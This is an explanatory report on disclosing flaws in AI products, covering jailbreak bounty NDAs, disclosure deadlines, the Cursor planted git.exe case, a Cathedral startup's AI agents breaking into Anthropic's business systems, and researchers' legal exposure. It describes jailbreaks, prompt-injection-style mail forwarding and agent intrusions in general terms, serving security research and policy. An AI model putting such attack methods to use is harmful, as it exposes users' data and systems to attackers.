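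**A hosted model** needs less time before publication because customers have nothing to install and attackers can't download the fix and study it. A new filter or a narrower permission may take hours. Retraining takes longer, but Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready 18 days after the government's order, under pressure that few reporters can apply. For most flaws in hosted models, 90 days looks generous, and 30 days with a possible extension looks about right.

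After a flaw in a hosted system is fixed, the reporter's account may be the only public record of it. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. If the reporter never publishes, people whose mail was exposed before the fix may never find out. The reporter therefore needs to save the evidence before the flaw is fixed.

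A jailbreak may never have a complete fix, so the parties can't sensibly make publication wait for one. Google has argued that such problems take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic built the Fable 5 classifier quickly, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but it didn't stop every attempt, which supports Google's view that a complete fix takes longer.

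Project Zero's rule of publishing on the deadline, even without a patch, doesn't transfer well to dangerous jailbreaks. Users can switch browsers when it publishes an unpatched browser bug, but the people a chemical weapon might hurt can't do anything useful with a prompt that helps someone build it. A better arrangement would set a fixed date for disclosing that the jailbreak exists and what it unlocks, and leave the prompt itself to a separate decision. The prompt might have to stay private for years if it still works on other companies' models.

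**An agent installed on users' machines** is closest to ordinary software. Users have to update it, and attackers can compare the new version with the old one to work out what changed. Vendors have traditionally delayed publishing details after releasing a patch. Silvanovich thinks this delay no longer serves its purpose because models can turn a patch into an attack almost at once, and that it gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Three days later, Anthropic shortened its own delay from 45 days to 30. The delay can still stop people who would only copy a published attack, but it's a poor defense against anyone willing to use a model to analyze the patch.

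Users of coding agents often need a warning before there is a patch. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported in September on eight flaws that let a downloaded code repository run commands through seven agents. Four still had no patch when the article appeared.

### Three sets of terms, and a policy that is hard to classify

When and how much a reporter may publish depends more on the channel than on how dangerous the vulnerability is. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has the most open terms. Reporters can publish "once timing is coordinated with Anthropic", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave put it, and can tell other vendors about the same jailbreak.

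Anthropic's and OpenAI's paid programs for biological jailbreaks, by contrast, restrict disclosure with no end date. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its express consent. OpenAI's disclosure restrictions, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

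Other channels, such as Google's legal form and xAI's safety address, have no terms on publication. People who use them haven't promised to keep quiet, but they also have nobody to agree on a publication date with and can't tell when it is safe to publish.

Anthropic's general policy for ordinary security bugs doesn't quite match any of these. Under the February 14, 2025 version, reporters may not tell the public or any third party about a flaw until they receive "prior written notice" from the company. In the same clause, Anthropic writes, "We fully support researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover." It says it asks only to coordinate the timing.

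The two statements are compatible if Anthropic always sends the notice promptly, but the policy sets no time limit for sending it and has no provision for what happens if it never comes. "Notice" is also ambiguous, since it could mean permission or just a message that the fix is live. Read strictly, the ban on telling third parties would keep the reporter from taking an unanswered report to CERT/CC, although reporters may tell other companies about similar flaws in those companies' own services.

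A reporter can reduce the uncertainty at the start by including any publication plans in the report, as Anthropic asks. The student could write, "I plan to publish on March 1 and am happy to discuss the date." The wording should not make the date depend on payment or anything else, because the policy forbids threats and requires reports to be unconditional. Anthropic alone decides whether a reporter has acted in good faith.

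### What AI companies do when they are the reporter

Anthropic and OpenAI also find flaws in other companies' software, and they give themselves more freedom to publish than they give outsiders. The table compares Anthropic's 2025 policy for outsiders with OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, whose new deadlines start in January 2027.

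| Situation | Outsider reporting to Anthropic | Anthropic reporting to others | OpenAI reporting to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal case | Wait for written notice; no date | Publish after 30 or 45 days, or once a patch is out | Publish usually with the vendor's consent; no date |
| Vendor doesn't answer | No exception | Go to a coordinator after 15 days, then publish at the deadline | May publish |
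| Attackers are using the flaw | No exception | Aim for 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish |
| The two sides disagree about severity | No exception | Generally accept the vendor's view | May publish |

Anthropic justifies its short deadlines by the growing chance that a second model will find the same bugs as the first. That reasoning applies equally to bugs in Anthropic's own website. Anthropic goes to a coordinator when its reports go unanswered for 15 days, and it has no obvious reason to deny outsiders the same step when it doesn't answer theirs.

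OpenAI is more consistent, because it avoids fixed dates both for reports it receives and for reports it makes. It says it keeps incoming reports confidential and works out a timeline with the reporter once "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place". But when OpenAI is the reporter, it can also publish if a vendor is unlikely to act or hasn't been diligent, or to protect its own property. It generally stays out of other companies' bug bounties. It gives no reason, but joining one would often mean accepting the vendor's rules about publication.

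Some of the difference is defensible. A second engineer at OpenAI reviews each report before it goes out, and a person at Anthropic confirms each finding, whereas a vendor doesn't know how carefully a stranger has worked. Anthropic also makes exceptions to its own deadlines for flaws that nobody can fix in 30 or 45 days, such as those in critical infrastructure, and a jailbreak that is hard to fix arguably deserves the same exception. Neither reason justifies giving an outsider with an ordinary, reproducible bug no publication date at all.

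Setting a deadline is easier than enforcing it. Anthropic admitted in November that some high and critical flaws it had reported were past its old 90-day limit and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. Many of them may be volunteers with long queues, so the leniency is understandable, but a vendor would like the same leniency from a graduate student who reports a flaw.

### The case for and against non-disclosure agreements

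Companies have a sound reason to want biological jailbreaks kept confidential, because a working prompt can stay dangerous even after one vendor has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reporting that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks. A confidentiality agreement also lets a vendor share sensitive material with testers, such as Anthropic's set of harmful biological questions.

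But the agreements cover much more than prompts and answers. Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to say that they found anything or to describe the classifiers they tested. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit and keep using it indefinitely. The company can therefore announce that its safeguards held up well, while participants who know of exceptions can't respond without permission.

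Because of this silence, a government deciding whether a model is safe to sell may not hear of a jailbreak that several testers have found, and other vendors may not either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has signed with one company may report the same jailbreak to another, and a careful person who isn't sure will probably say nothing. A hospital or school choosing between two assistants can't compare how often they fail.

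Strict agreements may also lead some people to publish their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers simply post theirs on X. In an online discussion of an OpenAI biological bounty, a person with relevant interests wrote that signing "is a lot to ask". Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wonders why anyone would sign "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Neither remark shows how many capable people stay away, and the vendors haven't published figures that would.

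Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but narrow them. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and any other vendor whose models have the same flaw. These changes would remove most of the harm the agreements cause while keeping most of the protection. However, more people would hold each dangerous prompt, so the recipients would need secure channels, and somebody would have to decide how much detail a general description could include before readers could use it to reproduce the attack.

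### The Cursor case

On July 14, 2026, the security company Mindgard published full details of a flaw in Cursor, an AI coding tool that runs on the programmer's own computer. When a programmer on Windows opened a project, Cursor searched several places, including the project itself, for Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. If the project contained a program named git.exe, Cursor ran it without asking. In *Cursor 0day*, Portnoy (2026) demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which Cursor kept opening.

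No model had to misbehave for this to work, so it was an ordinary software bug in an AI product. Portnoy gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Dec 15, 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's published security address |
| Dec 18 | Mindgard asks Cursor to confirm that the email arrived |
| Jan 13, 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| Jan 15 | Cursor's security chief blames a failed automation for the missing reply and invites Mindgard to a private bounty on HackerOne |
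| Jan 16 | The bounty rejects the report as "informative" and out of scope; Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
| Jan 20 | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the details |
| Feb 16 to Apr 1 | Mindgard asks for news, including from the security chief, and gets none |
| Jun 1 | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| Jul 14 | Mindgard publishes |

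By then 211 days had passed, more than twice the usual 90. Portnoy called full disclosure "the nuclear option" and argued that staying silent no longer served users, who could protect themselves if they knew about the flaw. He told companies how to block the file and told individuals to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. Mindgard stood to benefit from the attention, since it sells AI security testing and the post ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. It could have taken the case to CERT/CC, which usually steps in when a single vendor doesn't respond, but Portnoy doesn't mention trying.

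The day after publication, It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quoted a Cursor spokesperson as telling Dark Reading, "we are addressing this". Cursor said in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) that it had judged the report out of scope for its bounty. It argued that customers decide which projects to open, and that those who handle risky ones can switch on a feature called Workspace Trust. It pointed out that the attack needs Windows and a file with exactly that name in the project's main folder. It also took responsibility for not replying to the researcher promptly.

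Mindgard's July 27 reply, *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, objected that programmers open unfamiliar projects every day to inspect them and don't expect that to run anything. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features people use Cursor for. Makers of several other Git tools had treated the same weakness as a bug they should fix. Mindgard also thought Cursor had confused whether a report earns a bounty with whether customers are safe.

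Mindgard's argument is stronger, and Cursor's later actions support it. In August Cursor announced that it had changed how its editor finds Git, so that a planted file no longer runs, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. This is essentially the fix Mindgard had described in July. Cursor was right that an attacker first has to get someone to open a project containing the planted file. CISA's assessment in the public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), reflects both points, finding that attackers can't easily automate the attack but that it gives them total control. The security firm VulnCheck, not Cursor, created the record.

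The date of the fix is less clear. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reported that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published, and other press reports gave July 13, the day before publication. Yet Mindgard wrote on July 27 that there was no fix. Both claims could have been made in good faith, since Cursor had not announced the fix and Mindgard may have relied on an earlier test. The test log in Portnoy's post dates from April 30.

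Customers also had to guess whether the problem was fixed. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a Cursor user posting as NIEREIN (2026) wrote that their company's security team had paused use of the tool because its only information came from news articles. Their own test of a recent version suggested that the planted file no longer ran. Cursor eventually confirmed this in the thread and promised to work on how it communicates such issues.

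Outsiders can check much of this story. Anyone with a Windows computer and an old copy of Cursor can repeat the calculator test, and could narrow down the date of the fix by trying successive versions, which would be impossible with a hosted assistant. Readers have only Mindgard's account of the private emails and HackerOne messages. Cursor's admission that it was slow to reply fits that account, but outsiders can't tell whether its engineers spent the spring working on the flaw or ignoring it.

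The label on a closed report may not show whether the flaw was fixed. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor fixed a different flaw in three days and then closed the report as informative. A reporter deciding whether to publish should therefore retest the product rather than rely on the ticket's status.

### Publishing the effect without the method

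Reporters can also publish that a flaw exists and what it does without explaining how it works. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of even more limited disclosure. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the day the deadline expires, but would publish no technical details at that point. Customers who see the entry can ask the vendor about it, and the vendor can't claim it was never told.

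In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change. One reason for concern is that an attacker who learns that a product has an unfixed flaw knows where to look, and may find it quickly with current models. OpenAI gave the same warning in its plan for handling critical flaws, which Zorz quotes: "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

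How much a description reveals depends on the flaw. "This model can be talked into giving step-by-step help with a chemical weapon" gives an attacker almost no idea which words to use. Barton-Cooper published roughly that about xAI's model, leaving out the method, ten months after his unanswered email. But "this assistant can be made to forward your mail by a message you receive" gives away most of the idea, and anyone could start experimenting. The Cursor flaw was even harder to describe safely, because administrators needed the name of the file to block it, and the name revealed how the attack worked. Partial publication is therefore most useful for jailbreaks, where a full account would also do the most damage.

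If the reporter publishes the claim but withholds the method, readers have to take the reporter's word for it. They can't repeat the test or tell a serious jailbreak from a lucky screenshot or an exaggeration. A bare denial from the vendor is just as hard to check. The claim becomes more credible if a third party has reproduced the flaw, as HackerOne did with the Cursor flaw, or if the vendor confirms the report and gives the date of a fix. The reporter can still state the model and version, the number of attempts and successes, who judged the answers, and when the vendor received the report.

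The reporter can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code computed from its text. Anyone who later sees the report can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that the reporter had written the report before publishing the hash, but not that the report is accurate.

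## What can it cost a reporter to give a name?

Most reporters identify themselves to the vendor long before they decide whether to publish. Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules require testers to open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to every request. The company can then match a report to the tests behind it. This helps an honest tester show that they weren't an attacker, but it also gives an annoyed vendor a full record to search for rule violations.

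### Which costs have reporters actually paid?

The evidence that reporters fear punishment is much better than the evidence that they receive it. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed security researchers in 2016, 60 percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, severe critics of AI vendors, warn of legal risk for people who report jailbreaks, but they give no example of an AI vendor taking a reporter to court.

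| Possible cost | Reporters of AI flaws | Comparable cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit or prosecution | None known | A few arrests and convictions, and many more threats |
| Loss of an account | At least one ban, and a wave of warnings | In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied its political ads |
| Trouble with an employer | One well-documented case | No reliable count |
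| Exclusion from a program | None known | Valve banned a researcher in 2019 |
| Public dispute | Several in 2026 | Common |
| Harassment | No reliable count | State hackers have targeted well-known researchers |

Reporters who give their names can face legal action. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer 3,000 euros. While working for a client, he had found a password in a supplier's program, and the password opened a database of other companies' customers. The supplier went to the police. In 2022 police in Malta arrested a group of students who had told the maker of a timetable app about a flaw, given it three months to fix the problem and asked about a reward. Neither case involved AI, but someone who explores a database connected to a chatbot could easily end up in the programmer's position.

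The nearest known equivalent in AI comes from a copyright case. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that The New York Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, referring to prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI was defending itself in the lawsuit, not punishing someone for reporting a vulnerability. The Google researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data also used prompts, but nobody accused them of hacking.

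An account ban is probably the most likely consequence for a reporter who tests models, because a researcher and an attacker can send exactly the same prompts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accused AI companies of discouraging safety research by "implicitly threatening to ban" people who demonstrate flaws. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

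In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who had tried to draw out the hidden reasoning of its o1 model and warned that they could lose access. Marco Figueroa, who ran the 0DIN bounty program, said he received one of the emails. Since March 2026 OpenAI has invited reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about reasoning. A company can therefore come to reward the same kind of testing it once warned users about.

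A ban also hurts some people far more than others. The student with the penguin newsletter might lose a chat history, while a small company that built its product on the vendor's model could lose the product.

**Employers.** In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found what he considered a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. He reported it and then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the letter, and he did. OpenAI said his technique didn't get past its safeguards. The conflict was unusually direct because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, but many people who test models work for a company that buys from, sells to or invests in the developer.

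A vendor can exclude a named reporter from its reporting program. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, barred Vasily Kravets from its HackerOne program after he published a flaw that the program had rejected. Valve later called the rejection a mistake. Exclusion from an invitation-only program is harder to detect, since the vendor can just stop sending invitations.

A named reporter can face public attacks. Moussouris had only reviewed Amazon's findings about Fable 5, at Anthropic's request, when the Trump administration began calling her a "radical Democrat", Axios reported. Someone who made the original report under their own name could expect at least as much attention. Well-known researchers also attract thieves. Google has described North Korean hackers who befriended vulnerability researchers online to infect their computers, and an unpublished universal jailbreak would be worth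 stealing.

Many threats probably never become public, because a researcher who gives in to a lawyer's letter has little reason to publicize it. Failed threats can backfire on the vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft flaws as a reminder of what happens when vendors overreach with legal threats or break their promises.

### US law on good-faith testing

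The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. The owner can usually sue if the intrusion caused at least $5,000 in losses. The Act has no exception for good intentions.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The student who sends hidden text between two test accounts therefore seems safe, but someone who uses the same text to read a stranger's mail doesn't, even if they plan to report the flaw promptly.

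The law on jailbreaks is less clear. The user asks for forbidden text through an account they are allowed to use, which doesn't look much like entering a closed part of a computer. But the Court left open whether a written rule can close part of a system without a technical barrier.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under this law when the accused was doing good-faith security research. Under its definition, which HackerOne follows closely, the researcher must enter the computer only to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw. The researcher must also avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer.

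That policy gives a researcher less protection than a law would. The department can withdraw it, state prosecutors can apply their own computer-crime laws, and companies can still sue. It is also about security flaws, and Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The nurse who tests whether an assistant drops the word "not" may fall outside the policy. She probably doesn't need its protection, because she is only using her own account to summarize a letter.

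A second law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions, and security research already has one. In the 2024 round, researchers and companies including HackerOne supported a new exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful output. The Office recognized the value of the research but declined to recommend the exemption, finding that most of the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans and usage terms, didn't come from section 1201.

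This refusal doesn't mean that AI red-teaming is illegal, and the Office's reasoning suggests that ordinary prompting is not, because it usually doesn't bypass an access control. The exemption would have mattered more to someone who had to defeat one. The current exemptions last until October 2027, and researchers can ask again in the next round.

Breaking a vendor's usage terms is normally a breach of contract, not a crime. The vendor can close the account immediately and can also sue, though it would have to prove a loss to recover much. Cohen and Sherrets point out that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter researchers. A script that runs the nurse's letter 120 times could arguably break a ban on automatic data collection, even though an engineer needs the counts it produces.

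Companies sometimes sue over terms of use. In 2023 the social network X, which now belongs to the same company as xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that involved collecting posts. The center spent months defending itself before a judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed.

### The UK and the EU

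The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also makes unauthorized access a crime, and it has no public-interest defense. A British researcher who tests their own account within the vendor's rules faces little legal risk, but one who goes beyond those rules depends on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defense for researchers who meet certain conditions.

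EU countries treat reporters very differently. Since 2023 Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws in systems there without the owner's permission. They must intend no harm, do no more than necessary, and promptly tell both the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's consent to publish. Portugal adopted its own exemption in December 2025. Dutch prosecutors consider whether the researcher served the public interest and could have used a less intrusive method. France lets its cybersecurity agency keep a good-faith reporter's identity confidential. Germany's justice ministry proposed an exemption in 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could vote on it.

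These protections work poorly for hosted AI. A student in Brussels may be testing a model that runs on servers in Virginia, where Belgian law doesn't bind the vendor or the local prosecutor. A national duty to report can also conflict with a vendor's rules. For example, Anthropic's ban on telling third parties would keep a Belgian researcher from informing the national center until the company agreed.

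### When holding the evidence is a crime

Under a strict liability rule, someone can commit an offense without intending harm. People who work on AI flaws often apply the term to child sexual abuse material, where a researcher can break the law by creating, keeping or sending evidence that a model produces it.

The term is slightly inaccurate for US federal law, because prosecutors must prove that the person knew what the material was. But a research purpose is no defense, and the law covers computer-generated images that look real. Someone who had fewer than three images has a narrow defense to possession if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. A researcher who emails an image to the vendor as proof could lose that defense.

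A vendor that runs a US online service must also report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and its report can identify the user. Someone who reports a flaw involving such material could therefore be reported for a suspected crime. The vendor's safe harbor wouldn't help, since a company can give up its own right to sue but can't excuse a crime.

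Someone who comes across such output should stop testing and get legal advice before saving or forwarding anything. They can still describe the problem to the vendor in words, giving the model, the time and the kind of request. In November 2025 the British government proposed a better arrangement, under which it would authorize AI developers and child-safety groups to test models for this material.

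Weapons instructions don't usually fall under such a severe rule. In the UK it can be a crime to possess information useful to a terrorist, but a "reasonable excuse" is a defence, and academic research can qualify. A person who jailbreaks models for sport may find it harder to show a reasonable excuse than a university employee with an approved project.

### What three vendors promise

A safe harbor is meant to remove some of this uncertainty. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor terms in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI and 18 percent of those that don't. These figures don't measure how many of the terms cover testing a model.

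| | Anthropic, May 2026 | OpenAI, July 2024 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as good faith | Anthropic alone | OpenAI sets the rules; no outside judge | Microsoft |
| Model testing | Not clearly covered | Covered | Covered only within a bounty's scope |
| Test accounts | No promise | No express promise, but the policy overrides conflicting agreements | No express promise, but Microsoft waives conflicting site rules |
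| Other companies | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound, as Microsoft expressly warns |

Under its safe harbor, Anthropic "will not pursue any legal action because of your research or responsible disclosure." The promise applies if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that the person made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Participants must also have obeyed all applicable laws, so the promise is weakest where the law is unclear.

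Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but its current safe harbor doesn't clearly cover the testing used to find them. The February 2025 policy explicitly excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." Under both versions, Anthropic promises to protect the reporter's name unless the law requires disclosure, but it doesn't promise to leave the reporter's account open. Anthropic applies the policy in force when a report is made, so it helps to save a copy.

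OpenAI went further in a July 2024 copy of its bounty policy. It excluded jailbreaks from rewards but extended its safe harbor to "model issues research" that follows the policy. It also said the policy overrides any agreement that conflicts with it. That gives a banned tester a good argument for getting the account back, though OpenAI doesn't promise to restore it. A reporter who threatens OpenAI loses the protection.

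The copy is old, and in June 2026 OpenAI's short disclosure page had no safe-harbor clause of its own and referred readers to the bounty rules. According to SecurityWeek, the safety bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 follows the security bounty's rules with several additions. One addition requires anyone testing MCP, a common way of connecting models to outside tools and data, to obey the terms of any third party involved. If the penguin student's assistant fetched mail through such a connection, OpenAI's permission wouldn't cover the mail provider's servers.

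Microsoft addresses this problem most openly in its bounty terms. It treats research within the rules as authorized but warns that it can't stop another company from suing. It promises not to give the reporter's identity to an affected third party without written permission. Someone who finds a flaw shared by several vendors has good reason to look for a similar promise before signing a report.

### Proposals for a wider safe harbor

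In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The legal protection would be a promise by AI companies not to sue people for good-faith safety research. The technical protection would cover researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

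The technical protection matters because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who loses access in the middle of a study. Companies object, with good reason, that they can't wait to find out whether an account extracting weapons instructions belongs to a researcher, and that any attacker could claim to be one. Having someone vouch for researchers in advance answers most of this objection, but it favors people who already have an institution. A researcher working alone can appeal, but only after being banned.

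The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* includes safe harbor in its plan for reporting flaws. Cohen and Sherrets, who contributed to the paper, compare the plan to software disclosure programs, in which companies authorize outside testing in advance.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) turned part of this into standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. They cover tests of a model's behavior, including attempts to get around its safeguards. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorized work. HackerOne also recommends that a company not decide alone what counts as good faith, and that it never withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne's explanation doesn't mention account bans.

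HackerOne by default gives new programs its older safe harbor, which covers conventional security research. Companies have to opt in to the AI version, and adopting it doesn't bring jailbreaks into a bounty's scope. A company could therefore protect someone who tests a jailbreak without paying for it, much as OpenAI did in 2024.

It is hard to find a large AI developer that has adopted the AI terms. CyberScoop named none when it covered the launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer its request for comment. In May 2026, Anthropic's closed disclosure program was marked as covered by the older safe harbor in HackerOne's record, but the AI field was empty. Both fields were empty in the record for the bounty that replaced it. An empty field may mean only that nobody filled it in, but a reporter can't rely on it for protection.

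### The Cathedral dispute

Cathedral, a security startup, announced on October 26, 2026, that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) reports that four former Department of Government Efficiency staff had founded the company months earlier. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's rules for outside researchers. The agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies, and reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's models.

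Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral hadn't reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the findings' importance to national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good practice.

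A Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules. Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours may cover only the successful attempt. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

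Stamos's assessment supports Cathedral's finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. Under the May 2026 version, testers may do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a flaw exists. They must not access data deliberately, and if they see any by accident, they must report it and keep none of it. A tester could prove the flaw exists with one salary record. Reaching transcripts and messages as well looks like more than the minimum, though each may have been in a separate system that needed its own proof. The two companies' logs would show this, but neither company has published them.

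It was also unclear whether the outside software was in scope. Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded systems that third parties run, even under an Anthropic web address. The May 2026 bounty rules don't repeat that exclusion, but they refer throughout to testing "Anthropic's systems". The software's suppliers had promised Cathedral nothing, and neither Anthropic nor Cathedral has named them.

Anthropic's accusation put Cathedral's legal protection in doubt, because Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. Anthropic does not appear to have sued. Cathedral also gained from signing, since it sells AI security tools and a national newspaper described what its agents could do. A graduate student facing the same accusation would have no product to sell and probably no lawyer. Before following a flaw into another company's software, the student should ask Anthropic in writing whether that is allowed,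 and keep a full log of every test.

### What a name earns

The usual reward for a signed report is public credit. Anthropic offers to name the reporter in anything it publishes about the flaw, if the reporter agrees. In 2024 OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led it to change its code or settings. Both offers suit security bugs better than model flaws. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, which also promises credit, excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations.

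OpenAI's security bounty had paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and late March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is between 11 and 12 a month across all its products, though the total doesn't show how many other people sent reports and got nothing. In 2024 most rewards ranged from $200 to $6,500. Anthropic sometimes pays $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

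The non-disclosure agreement in Anthropic's biological jailbreak program prevents participants from listing a jailbreak on a résumé without permission, even if the company paid them for it. For someone early in a career, a smaller reward with the right to publish may be worth more.

Academics need their names on their findings because universities judge them largely by their publications. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT gave OpenAI time to respond, then published under their own names and received credit for a result that others have built on. A researcher who stays silent may lose all credit if another team finds the same flaw.

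A record of good reports probably helps people find work, but there is little systematic evidence of how much. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers in that group, later moved from Google to Anthropic. He was already among the best-known people in the field, so his case is weak evidence of how much one bug report would help an unknown student.

A reporter whom the vendor can reach also has some influence over the fix. Engineers can ask which settings the reporter used, and the reporter can object to a wrong decision or retest the product after an update. Mindgard got its Cursor report reopened by objecting the day the bounty program rejected it. To do this, a reporter needs a contact address they check, but not necessarily a legal name.

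## How can a report be made without a legal name, and what is lost?

The student with the penguin newsletter could sign the report with their own name or their university's. They could also use a pseudonym that they keep for later reports, or send a single message that nobody can connect to them. Or they could ask a professor, a lawyer, a bounty platform or a coordinator such as CERT/CC to pass the report on without telling the vendor who found the flaw.

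| | Legal name or institution | Lasting pseudonym | One-off anonymous message | Go-between who knows the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Direct | Direct, through the pseudonym's account | None, unless the sender leaves an address and checks it | Possible, but slower |
| Payment | Yes | Only if whoever pays learns the legal name | Practically none | Possible if the go-between pays or runs the bounty |
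| Credit | To the person | To the pseudonym | To "Anonymous" | To the person, a pseudonym or "Anonymous" |
| Protection from the vendor | Only the vendor's promises | Partial, since test logs may identify the account | Partial, for the same reason | Partial, unless the go-between also does the testing |
| Protection from the public | Good only if the vendor keeps the name private | Good until someone links the pseudonym to a person | Good | Good if the go-between stays quiet |
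| Record for later reports | Yes | Yes, under the pseudonym | None | Mostly with the go-between |

Losing the follow-up questions matters more for AI flaws than for most software bugs. If the nurse's dropped "not" doesn't appear in an engineer's first ten tries, the engineer needs to ask whether she had memory switched on. A sender who can't answer has to include every relevant version, setting and count in the first message. A one-off message works better for a flaw that appears every time, like the one that made Cursor run a planted git.exe.

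An anonymous sender can still claim credit later. Before sending the report, they join their name to a long random string and include a cryptographic hash of the two in the message. When they reveal the name and the string, anyone with the original message can recompute the hash. The random string prevents the vendor from identifying them by hashing the names of likely researchers and looking for a match. This method won't produce a bounty, however. Under HackerOne's *Embedded Submission Form*, the instructions for a form that vendors can put on their own websites, nobody can later claim an anonymous report for payment or reputation.

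### How common anonymous reports are

Software vendors have long accepted reports from people who don't want public credit. A September 2026 copy of GCVE's *Contributors*, which counts credits in a European vulnerability database, lists "Anonymous" on 1,129 advisories, "an anonymous party" on 24, and "an anonymous researcher" on 20.

Another 64 credits, spelled three different ways, go to someone anonymous "working with" the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro program that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the vendors. Because the program pays finders, it has to know more about them than the public does.

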